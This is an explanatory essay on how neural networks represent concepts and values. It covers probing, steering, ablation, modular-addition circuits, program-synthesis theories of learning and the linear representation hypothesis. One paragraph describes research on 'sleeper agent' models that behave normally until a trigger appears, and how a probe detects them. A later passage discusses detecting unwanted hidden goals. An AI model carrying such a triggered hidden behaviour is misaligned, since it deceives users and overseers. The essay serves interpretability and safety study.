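# How Neural Networks Represent Abstractions and Values, and Why a Theory of Algorithm Formation Turns on the Question

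## What it means for a network to represent something

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. During training, the network develops internal states that vary with things such as the grammar of a sentence, the position of the pieces on a board or the tone of a request. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy call these states representations, though they disagree about what a state must do to count as one.

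Two questions about these states remain open. The first is whether a network holds a concept as a direction, a curved surface, a pattern of connections or something else, and whether it holds anything like values in the same way. The second is how training turns random weights into a procedure that works. According to one strong claim, no theory of how networks form algorithms can be complete until the first question is answered. The central question is whether that claim is true.

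### Weights, activations and layers

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations depend on the input. A list of 768 activations can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and the "directions" and "shapes" inside a network are directions and shapes in that space.

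Training by gradient descent starts from random weights. A program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a score for its error (the loss), and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Developers choose the data, the loss and the size of the network, but not the procedure that the final weights carry out. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), in almost all cases developers do not understand that procedure.

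The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running list of numbers for each token's position, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it twice. First, attention brings in information from other positions. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms what is at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

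stream after layer ℓ = stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

At any point, the stream is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers can therefore isolate what one component contributed, or add a contribution of their own. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Post-training changes the same weights, using further examples and rewards, until the model answers as an assistant. A structure inside an assistant may have formed in either stage, and comparing the assistant with its base model does not always show which. Barez and colleagues note that the direction that represents a property can rotate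 during post-training, and that current methods of comparison can mistake the rotated direction for a new one.

### Probes

Harding observes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that, in everyday machine learning usage, any internal state of a network counts as a representation. In that sense, networks trivially represent things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the alternatives into three levels: a state may carry information about something, it may carry useful information in a usable format, or the system may actually use that information. Experiments on networks suggest three slightly different tests, each stricter than the last: whether a researcher can read a property from the activations, whether changing the activations changes behaviour, and whether the network itself uses the information in its normal operation.

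The first test uses a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property from the network's activations. They run the network on labelled inputs, such as sentences with every noun and verb marked, and record the activations at one layer. They then train the probe on some of these activations and measure its accuracy on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum.

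A probe can be highly accurate either because the activations encode the property or because the probe has learned to compute it. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn to compute anything that is computable from the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem on the language model ELMo. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech. As a control, they assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo could not have encoded tags invented after it was trained, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on parts of speech and 92.8 percent on the random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. The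 two probes predict parts of speech about equally well, but the first one's accuracy is little evidence about ELMo, because that probe did almost as well by memorising random tags.

The control also made it less clear which of ELMo's layers better represents parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags was wider on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

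Results like these favour simple probes, but a simple probe can make the opposite error and miss information that is present. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network. Baker and colleagues draw a parallel with biological vision, where the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes much more processing.

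Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads, which may be left over from earlier processing. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters took the average activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes, and subtracted the average for the same kind of question followed by no. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99 percent, where guessing would score 50. It can therefore serve as an excellent alarm even if the models do not use it. But the result does not show that the models use any internal record of being dangerous. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of prompt lie so far apart in activation space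 that many directions would separate them.

### Steering and ablation

In the second test, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. In steering, they add a vector *v* to the residual stream while the model runs, so that the activations *h* become *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A common way to obtain *v* is to take the average activations over requests that a model refuses and subtract the average over requests that it answers. Arditi and colleagues (2024) built a refusal direction this way, and interventions on it strongly changed whether models refused. In ablation, researchers remove the component of *h* along a direction *w* of length one by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*.

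The usual ablation test deletes the direction a probe reads and measures how much the model's performance drops. The size of the drop doesn't establish whether the model needs the information, because the deletion can leave the information in place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a fresh probe on the altered activations after the deletion, and in every case it recovered the original accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose a network writes a yes-or-no fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can read *y* without loss. If the later layers read the first copy, performance collapses even though the information is still there. If they read the second, performance doesn't change even though the model depends on *y*.

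Jiang's remedy is to remove one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy this way, but under 3 percent when the same number of random directions was removed. On one task, removing just the single direction had reduced one of those models' accuracy by only 0.02 percent. But the remedy removes only what linear probes can find, and *Amnesic Probing* (2020) warns that a network may intertwine one property with others, so that erasing it damages them too.

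Steering has a different weakness. It may put the network in a state it would never enter by itself. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as fifteen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and that this can activate hidden circuits whose effects look like confirmation. Makelov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated one such case, in which an intervention changed the output as if a feature had changed, but the effect travelled along a dormant pathway parallel to the one under study. Researchers still dispute how common this is, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

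### Use in the ordinary course of work

A model can respond to an injected vector even if it never relies on anything like it in normal operation. The third test therefore requires that the network produce the state itself, on the inputs it normally receives, and that later steps use the state as information about the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the last condition with a map of Toronto that someone can use only to soak up spilled milk. The map has an effect, but the effect doesn't depend on what the map shows about Toronto.

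The interchange intervention, also called activation patching, comes closest to testing whether a network represents a property. Researchers run the model on two natural inputs that differ in the property and copy the relevant part of the activations from one run into the other. For example, they might use the phrases "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinet". If copying the part that a probe reads as "singular" from the first run makes the model continue the second phrase with "is", the later layers are responding to that part as grammatical number. The network produced the copied values itself, and researchers haven't scaled them up. The combination may still be unnatural, because the rest of the state comes from another sentence. A null result is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the copied part, because transformers often carry the same information along several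 routes, and a second route can produce the same output when researchers alter the first.

A network's mistakes can also provide evidence of what it represents. One of Harding's criteria for representation is that a state could, in principle, misrepresent its property. Harding imagines BERT, an early language model, judging the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the activations to encode "noun" should make BERT judge the sentence grammatical. Yetman rejects the possibility of error as a requirement because an inaccurate representation can still lead to success. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways still works for a driver who stays on them. The dispute matters more for definitions than for experiments, because on either view, fixing a network's own error by correcting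 one internal state is good evidence that the network uses that state.

Passing this test does not determine what the state represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog, in which a brain region responds to moving dark spots and drives the strike at prey. Researchers have known this for decades and still debate whether the activity represents prey, food, or merely something small, dark and moving. Similarly, a state in a language model that tracks "harmful request" on every prompt in an experiment could equally be tracking "request of the kind that developers penalised". Distinguishing the two would require prompts on which they differ.

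### Functions and algorithms

A function specifies which output goes with each input. An algorithm is a series of steps that produces those outputs, and many algorithms can compute the same function. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The circuit checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers match. It outputs 1 exactly when the number of ones in the input is even. Counting the ones or looking up each case in a sixteen-row table would give the same outputs, but only the matching procedure needs an internal state for whether the first two inputs match.

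Testing a network on new inputs can rule out some of the procedures it might be using. In Yetman's example, a method for multiplying gives an answer for 13 × 12, but a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not. Yetman applies this to an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a transformer only on move sequences from the board game Othello. Its moves were legal 99.99 percent of the time. They then retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the possible lines of play and tested it on the full range, where 99.98 percent of its moves were legal. A stored list of past games could not have produced this result. The experiment does not establish which procedure the network used, and that procedure need not resemble a human method. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It used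 a method based on the Fourier transform, a technique for re-expressing data as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Algorithm formation is the process by which training turns unstructured weights into a step-by-step procedure that works on unseen inputs. The steps act on intermediate quantities, so describing the procedure requires explaining how the network represents those quantities. This is the main reason for the claim that a theory of algorithm formation needs an account of representation first.

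### Three things called value

The word "value" has three meanings in discussions of language models. One is a success estimate, an internal prediction of how likely the present course is to succeed. This is the meaning used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. For example, a model halfway through a long calculation has a success estimate if its activations contain a number that rises and falls with the chance of a correct final answer.

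A preference representation is an internal state that tracks how strongly the model favours an option and helps cause its choice. Suppose a model can either write a poem or format a table, and regularly picks the poem. A state would be a candidate if it is higher for the poem than for the table, and the model picks the table instead when researchers lower it.

A value concept is a representation of a human value as a topic, whether or not the model acts on that value. For example, a model that summarises a court ruling on fair pay draws on some concept of fairness, even if it would not act fairly itself. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes attempts to extract such concepts, including morality, from language models.

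Evidence that a model has a success estimate, a value concept or a preference is not evidence that it has either of the others. A model can be almost certain to format a table correctly and still choose to write a poem, and it can recognise cruelty accurately while writing a villain's lines. Yetman separates states that describe how things are from states that direct a system towards how things should be, and offers an account only of the first. Success estimates and value concepts are descriptive, so researchers can check them against the facts. A preference is at least partly directive, so researchers need to check it against what the model chooses. If adding a "fairness" direction makes a model write more about fairness, that is evidence of a value concept that steering can affect. For evidence of a preference, the same direction would also have to change which option the model chooses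 when fairness is not the topic, and the state would have to influence the model's choices without any intervention.

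## Why a theory of algorithm formation needs an account of representation

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), by Zach Furman, who works on the mathematics of learning, is the fullest statement of the claim that representation comes first. Furman proposes that training a neural network amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. He says the idea is common at the leading AI companies and among people who study the internal workings of networks, but is not accepted in machine learning at large. He points out that if networks learn programs, a theory of learning must explain what a program is when the only thing to inspect is a list of weights, and that nobody has a definition that does this.

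### Addition on a clock

The best-understood example is modular addition, where sums wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add this way with 113 numbers instead of twelve. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested it on the rest. The network eventually answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly, and the researchers worked out its method from the weights.

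The method treats numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Adding them gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is the position of 2.

The network stores each angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine. The number 9 becomes (0, −1) and 5 becomes (−0.87, 0.5). Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum:

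cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 + 5 these come to 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of 60 degrees. According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention and MLP layers do the multiplying. The output weights then give each candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*P*)

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, *P* is the count of numbers on the clock, and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. At *k* = 1 the numbers go around the circle in their usual order, 30 degrees apart. At *k* = 5 each number is 150 degrees past the one before. At either frequency the score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

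A single frequency only weakly separates the right answer from its neighbours. At *k* = 1, the right answer, 2, scores 1, but the wrong answer 3 scores 0.87, so the model would give them similar probabilities. At *k* = 5, the right answer still scores 1, but 3 scores −0.87. The network adds the scores from its frequencies, giving the right answer a total of 2 and the wrong answer a total of 0.

| Hours from the right answer | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 5 | Total |
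| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The closest wrong answer is now two hours away and has half the correct answer's score. With 113 numbers, wrong answers can score much closer to the correct one. At *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. Adding *k* = 35, where it scores −0.990, rules it out, but an answer that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those two frequencies. Adding *k* = 52, where that answer scores −0.56, lowers its total. The network used five frequencies in all.

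Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines made the network do worse than uniform guessing, while removing every other frequency from the outputs reduced the loss by 70 percent. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular layout as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

A lookup table containing only the answers to the roughly 3,800 training pairs would fit the same training data perfectly. Early in training, the network behaves much like such a table, getting the training pairs right but doing poorly on the others. The training data therefore cannot explain why the network ends up with the trigonometric method. Furman notes that the cause in this case must be weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the weights during training.

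### From learned procedures to a missing definition

Furman takes cases like this as evidence that networks learn procedures, not only tables of inputs and outputs. He defines a program as a solution composed of small pieces that each operate on only a few inputs. Without that limit, a single piece could take the whole input and be a lookup table. Any network composes simple operations by design, so the claim has to be about what training builds out of them. He compares the architecture to a programmable chip, and the weights to the settings that turn the chip into a particular circuit. His other main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Olah and colleagues (2020) traced a car detector back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies.

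Such complete accounts are rare. Furman concedes that existing tools usually explain only a small part of a language model's network, and suggests that they may be applied at the wrong level. He cites a study that used neuroscience methods on the processor of an old game console and failed to recover the software it was running. Failing to find a program is therefore weak evidence that none exists. This also makes the premise hard to refute, and for large models it is still a hypothesis.

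Programs are discrete. If a programmer replaces an addition with a subtraction, the result is a different program, with nothing halfway between the two. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, observe that ordinary program codes therefore don't form a meaningful "space". Gradient descent, however, moves in small steps through the space of a network's weights. So a theory of algorithm formation has to explain how small steps can end at a discrete object.

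Different programs can compute the same function. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, a table of all 144 sums gives the same answers as the method that uses angles. The definition of a network's program therefore has to refer to the weights, or to the computation they carry out, as well as the answers.

Trained networks may provide subtler examples. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition with 59 numbers and reported two procedures that both reached perfect accuracy. The Clock adds angles as described above, while the Pizza averages the two numbers' points on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the average for 1 + 1 is at 30 degrees and the average for 9 + 5 is at 210 degrees, directly across the centre. The average for every pair that sums to 2 falls on this line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails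 for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, since 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both average to the exact centre although their answers are 8 and 10. The networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the same published models and disagreed. It found that in both models, the inputs to the neurons at a given frequency lie on the same flat disc, as expected under the Pizza, and concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both models as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way to recover a number from its remainders after several divisions. If these papers are right, the multiplications in the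 worked example misdescribe an intermediate step, but its description of the circles still holds.

This dispute is partly factual and partly about how much two networks must have in common to count as running the same algorithm. More measurements of the weights won't settle the second part. It arises even within one study, in which Nanda and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network used between three and five frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks. Whether the networks learned one algorithm or five depends on how we define "the same algorithm."

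Furman argues that because networks are smooth, weight space can't be divided into regions, one for each program. A network could contain both a lookup table and the angle method and add their scores, giving weight *t* to the method and 1 − *t* to the table. As *t* rises from 0 to 1, the table turns into the method. The network answers the training pairs correctly throughout, its scores change smoothly, and different unseen pairs switch to the right answer at different values of *t*, so no single value marks the change of program. Real training can look similar. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, behaviour on the training pairs moved smoothly from the memorised solution to the trigonometric one. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that some networks are hybrids, using some circles as a Clock and others as a Pizza.

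A definition may still be possible without a sharp line, just as people can map hills that have no exact edge. The argument rules out only definitions that assign every setting of the weights to exactly one program. Furman concludes that his hypothesis needs a geometric account of a space of programs, which does not yet exist. Without that account, a theory of how procedures form lacks a definition of a procedure.

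### An attempt at the definition

Furman finds a clue in degeneracies, places in weight space where the weights can change in some way without changing the network's behaviour. The simplest example is a dead neuron, one that never becomes active. A network with dead neurons works like a smaller network, so its effective size depends on where it is in weight space. Adding or removing a subroutine could then mean moving from one place to another.

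Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, develop this idea for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A universal machine can run any Turing machine by reading that machine's rules from another tape. They suppose that the universal machine sometimes misreads an entry, with a probability that can take any value. Ordinary programs then become points in a continuous space, and the loss around each point shows how much each kind of error matters. Some errors ruin the output, some make no difference, and some cancel each other out.

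One of their examples is a small machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The space around it has 30 directions, and when they ran the machine for two steps on strings of one or two letters, only four of these affected the loss to second order. One of the four corresponds to errors in the rule that keeps the machine in its accepting state when it reads an A, where an error would obviously do damage. Two programs with the same outputs can differ in the geometry around them, so this geometry can distinguish them.

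Murfet and Troiani argue by example because there is no general formal definition of a program's internal structure to check theirs against. The gap that Furman describes therefore exists for programs as well as neural networks. Murfet and Troiani's construction also depends on choices, such as which universal machine to use. Its extension to neural networks is a hypothesis within singular learning theory, which studies how degeneracies affect learning.

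### The search problem

Even with a definition of programs in weight space, a theory would still have to explain how training finds good ones. Furman treats this as a separate problem, and his benchmark for it is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. After the digits 0101010101, for example, a program that repeats "01" predicts a 0. A program that lists those ten digits and then prints a 1 also fits, but it counts for less because it is longer. The method's total error exceeds that of any computable rival by at most a constant that depends on the rival's complexity. But no computer can carry out the method, and even the approximations take exponential time or worse.

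According to the hypothesis, deep learning achieves something similar with a feasible amount of computation. That leaves two things to explain. The first is where any preference for simple programs comes from, since the loss contains no term for program length. The second is how gradient descent finds good programs without trying them all, when it uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights.

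Search is arguably the deeper problem. A commenter on the essay argued that if standard architectures already favour simple functions, the hard part is finding one that fits the data, which is the job of training. Furman himself gives an example from cryptography. A pseudorandom function is a program whose outputs no efficient test can tell from random ones. Someone could write such a function directly into the weights of a large enough network, but no training method that runs in a reasonable time can learn it from examples, because such a method could be used as an efficient test and would break the cryptography.

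Parity is a more everyday case, in which the task is to decide whether the number of ones among *k* particular digits, out of *n*, is odd. The program is short, but learning it from examples takes on the order of *n* to the power *k* steps, or a million steps for three digits out of a hundred and a trillion for six. Another commenter recalled an experiment in which a network had to combine *k* simple judgements about images in this way. Training stalled at about *k* = 4, but succeeded at *k* = 20 when the experimenters also supplied the answer to each judgement. In all these examples, the network can hold the program but training fails to find it. Researchers can establish this from accuracy alone, without an account of how networks represent programs.

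The opposite case is that nobody can pose the search problem properly without an account of representation. The reader who had stressed training proposed speaking of simple functions instead of programs. That reader argued that a network with its weights is already a program, that all networks of one architecture are programs of equal length, and that how well a network does on new inputs depends only on the function it computes. Furman replied that the parameters determine an effective program, which determines a function. Two settings of the weights can compute the same function everywhere, and so have the same loss, yet develop differently under further training. Moreover, a function is simple if some short program computes it, but that program may be nothing like the one in the network, which is the only one gradient descent can modify.

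Furman traces both problems, representation and search, to the map from weights to functions. The loss is a simple measure of the distance between the network's function and the target, and many kinds of model that learn far less well use the same measure. Whatever is special about networks should therefore lie in the map. Representation then concerns what the map encodes at each point, and search concerns the routes between points. He admits this argument is not conclusive, since it treats factors such as the choice of optimiser as secondary.

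Which case is stronger depends on what the theory has to explain. If it only has to predict whether training will reach a given accuracy, it can work with functions alone. But to explain why training produced the angle method rather than a table of all 12,769 sums, it has to distinguish two sets of weights that give identical answers. A theory of algorithm formation has to explain differences of this kind, so Furman is right on this point.

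But he is right only about completing such a theory, because work on one can start without a general account of representation. Nanda and colleagues had no general definition of a program when they tracked the trigonometric method as it formed. They measured how well the network did with only its five key frequencies and how well it did without them. These measures work for one task on small networks, and the researchers could devise them only after working out how the finished network represents numbers. Their success therefore supports a local version of the claim, in which each algorithm needs its own account of representation, but it doesn't show whether a general account exists.

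### Fancy curves, synthesis and induction

The sharpest objection in the comments came from a reader with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory, who saw no point in the essay beyond the idea that programs are "fancy curves". Furman answered that the reader had his claim backwards. It is almost trivially true that searching for programs is a special case of fitting functions to data. Furman claims instead that gradient descent on a deep network, one method that looks like generic curve fitting, behaves like a search through programs that is biased toward simple ones. Polynomial regression does not, because the practitioner chooses a narrow family of curves in advance.

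The two also disagreed about the word "synthesis". In the reader's field, it refers to practical techniques for generating code from specifications, examples or feedback, and learning programs from data is usually called "program induction". Furman preferred "synthesis" because "induction" suggests predicting sequences, and because he expects gradient descent to build programs piece by piece instead of enumerating them. The reader pointed out that enumeration is a standard synthesis technique, so the word doesn't make the distinction Furman wanted. The reader then reread the essay with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis" and complained instead that the thesis was obvious. Furman replied that many people in machine learning still regard networks as black boxes that approximate functions.

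Another objection in the comments is to the hypothesis itself. Architecture and training on altered copies of the data both affect how well networks generalise, which suggests that a universal preference for simplicity is not the whole explanation. None of these objections includes a definition of a program in weight space, so the representation problem remains even if one rejects the comparison with Solomonoff induction.

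### Where values enter

The same gap affects questions about values. Suppose developers train a model to be honest and want to know whether honesty became one of its goals. A model with that goal and a model with a large collection of separate habits could give the same answers on every test, just as the table and the angle method give the same sums. Any difference between them is internal, and researchers looking for it have to assume something about how the goal would be represented. The goal might be a direction in the activations that later layers use when the model chooses between replies. It might instead depend on an estimate of where each reply would lead, or on a pattern of weights that shows up in no single activation. A probe built to find a direction could miss the other two, so a negative result would not show that the model lacks the goal.

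If a goal can form as gradually as the trigonometric method did, there may be no exact step at which the model acquired it, and a model partway through training may have something between a set of habits and a goal. Developers who want to catch an unwanted goal early would then need to measure how far it has formed. Researchers could do this for modular addition because they knew which frequencies to look for, but they would first have to know what corresponds to those frequencies in the case of a goal.

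## Concepts as directions in activation space

According to the linear representation hypothesis, the most common proposal, a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and moving further along that direction means more of the concept. The hypothesis grew out of work on word embeddings, the vectors of numbers that early language models learned for each word. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if one vector for gender separated both pairs.

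The pattern was less regular than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, completed 75 percent of the analogies on one test but under 30 percent on a larger one. They found five papers that had used the hypothesis's name by the end of 2022, and 612 by the end of 2025.

### A direction from two averages

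The simplest way to find a candidate direction is to subtract the average activations on one set of texts from the average on another, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (2, 1) on cheerful texts and (0, 1) on gloomy ones. The candidate direction is the difference, (2, 0). Its second number is zero because the second activation has the same average in both groups.

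To read the mood of a new text with activations (1.5, 4), researchers scale the direction (2, 0) to length one, which gives (1, 0), and take its dot product with the activations. The result is 1.5. The cheerful texts average 2 on this scale and the gloomy ones 0, so the new text counts as cheerful. To shift a gloomy text's activations of (0.2, 4) toward cheerful, they add (2, 0) and get (2.2, 4). To delete the mood information, they set the first number to zero.

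The effect of adding the vector depends on its length, while the effect of deleting it depends only on the line it lies along. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector at full length but rescaled it before deleting it. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction, although strictly one concerns a vector and the other a line.

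The method also picks up anything else that differs between the groups. If the cheerful texts were also longer, and length raised their second average to 3, the direction would be (2, 2), a mixture of mood and length. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the method can also miss a property altogether. If half the cheerful texts were at 2, the other half at −2, and the gloomy ones at 0, both groups would average 0 and the method would find no difference, even though the groups never overlap.

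### Reading, changing and adding

The hypothesis combines three claims that can be true or false separately. One is that a linear probe can read the concept. Another is that adding a vector to the activations changes the output as if the concept had changed. The third is that concepts combine by addition, and recent theoretical papers take this as their definition. In Shi and colleagues' version, the activations *h* on an input *x* are approximately a weighted sum:

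*h*(*x*) ≈ *ρ*₁(*x*)*w*₁ + *ρ*₂(*x*)*w*₂ + … + *ρ*ₘ(*x*)*w*ₘ

Each *ρ* is the amount of one concept in the input, and each *w* is that concept's direction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds that the amounts are never negative and that only a limited number are above zero on any input. These restrictions matter because many different sets of directions can add up to the same activations. The paper proves that, if the restrictions hold and the inputs cover every combination of concepts, any rival set that is efficient in size and description length will sometimes need at least twice as many directions to describe an input.

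Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the concepts "cat" and "happy" to show that the vector a network adds to represent a concept can differ from the vector that reads it correctly. Suppose the network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), so a text about a happy cat gives (2, 1). Projecting onto (1, 0) gives 2 units of cat instead of 1, because "happy" points partly the same way. The probe (1, −1) correctly gives 1 for "cat", 0 for "happy" and 1 for the happy cat. If happy texts are equally common among cat texts and other texts, subtracting the mean activation of the other texts from that of the cat texts gives (1, 0), the vector to add. When many concepts are active at once, interference between their directions can make every linear probe fail.

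Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed the best-known way to connect the claims. They consider pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". In their version of the hypothesis, the vector differences for all such pairs lie along one line, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. According to *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the added vector must also leave the probabilities of independent concepts unchanged.

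Park and colleagues then look for a new way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. In the example, this means redrawing the axes so that "cat" becomes (1, 0) and "happy" becomes (0, 1). Each concept's probe then equals the vector that writes it. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, they estimate this inner product from the weights of the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for words.

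Researchers found directions in Llama 2 for gender, for translation from English to French, and for the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. The directions for independent concepts were nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions are nearly perpendicular too. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016.

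Lee and colleagues argue that none of this can be tested until researchers say which concept they mean. The hypothesis that networks represent *all* features as directions is false, since some concepts need several dimensions, and no counterexample can refute the weaker hypothesis that networks represent *some* features this way. They therefore define a specific feature as linearly represented at a given layer of a given model if some linear probe can predict it on a given set of inputs within a tolerated error. This definition does not require the model to use the feature.

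### Boards, maps and refusals

A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers define the feature. In a second 2023 study, Nanda and others trained linear probes on an Othello transformer of the kind that Li and colleagues had built. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62 to 75 percent of the time. Probes for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", from the perspective of the player about to move, reached 99 percent at the fourth layer. Either description can be converted into the other by using whose turn it is, but the conversion reverses on every move, and a weighted sum of "mine" and "whose turn" can't perform that reversal. The colour probes scored low because of the concept the researchers had chosen, even though the network represented the board linearly.

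Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) looked for quantities instead of categories. They fitted linear probes to the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. The probes worked, and their accuracy levelled off about halfway through the network. This is evidence only that these quantities can be read from the activations. The refusal direction is stronger evidence because, in several chat models, it both predicts and controls refusals.

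Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 test of six properties, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, in which probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. But results for one concept do not automatically carry over to another, and Levine says steering is often brittle and unreliable.

Fewer studies test whether concept vectors add. Shi and colleagues describe one by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on GPT-2 small. The model reads sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and it has to name the recipient. Earlier work had identified the attributes that matter, such as which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for each value of each attribute, then rebuilt every activation as the overall average plus one vector per attribute. The model could still do the task with the rebuilt activations,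 but not when everything these vectors could express was removed. Swapping individual attribute vectors had much the same effect as copying in activations from a different sentence. The additive description therefore holds well for this task, but the researchers had to know the attributes in advance.

### Why directions might form

The clearest explanation starts at the last layer. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activations *h* with a vector *u* that it has learned for that word. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and it follows that

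log( P(queen) / P(king) ) = *h* · (*u*queen − *u*king)

The right-hand side is a linear probe. Adding a fixed vector to *h* therefore multiplies the odds of "queen" over "king" by the same factor in every context. If a concept shifts the odds of many word pairs this way in the training data, one direction can produce all of those shifts.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) develops this into a proof that relies partly on gradient descent. Many settings of the weights can fit the data, and the loss alone may not select a linear one, but training can. It is known that when a linear classifier can separate its examples perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and gradient descent gradually turns them towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups. If many contexts differ in the same concept, a similar effect can align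 the differences between their representations. The proof assumes a simplified world in which hidden yes-or-no concepts generate the text, and it does not follow a real transformer through training.

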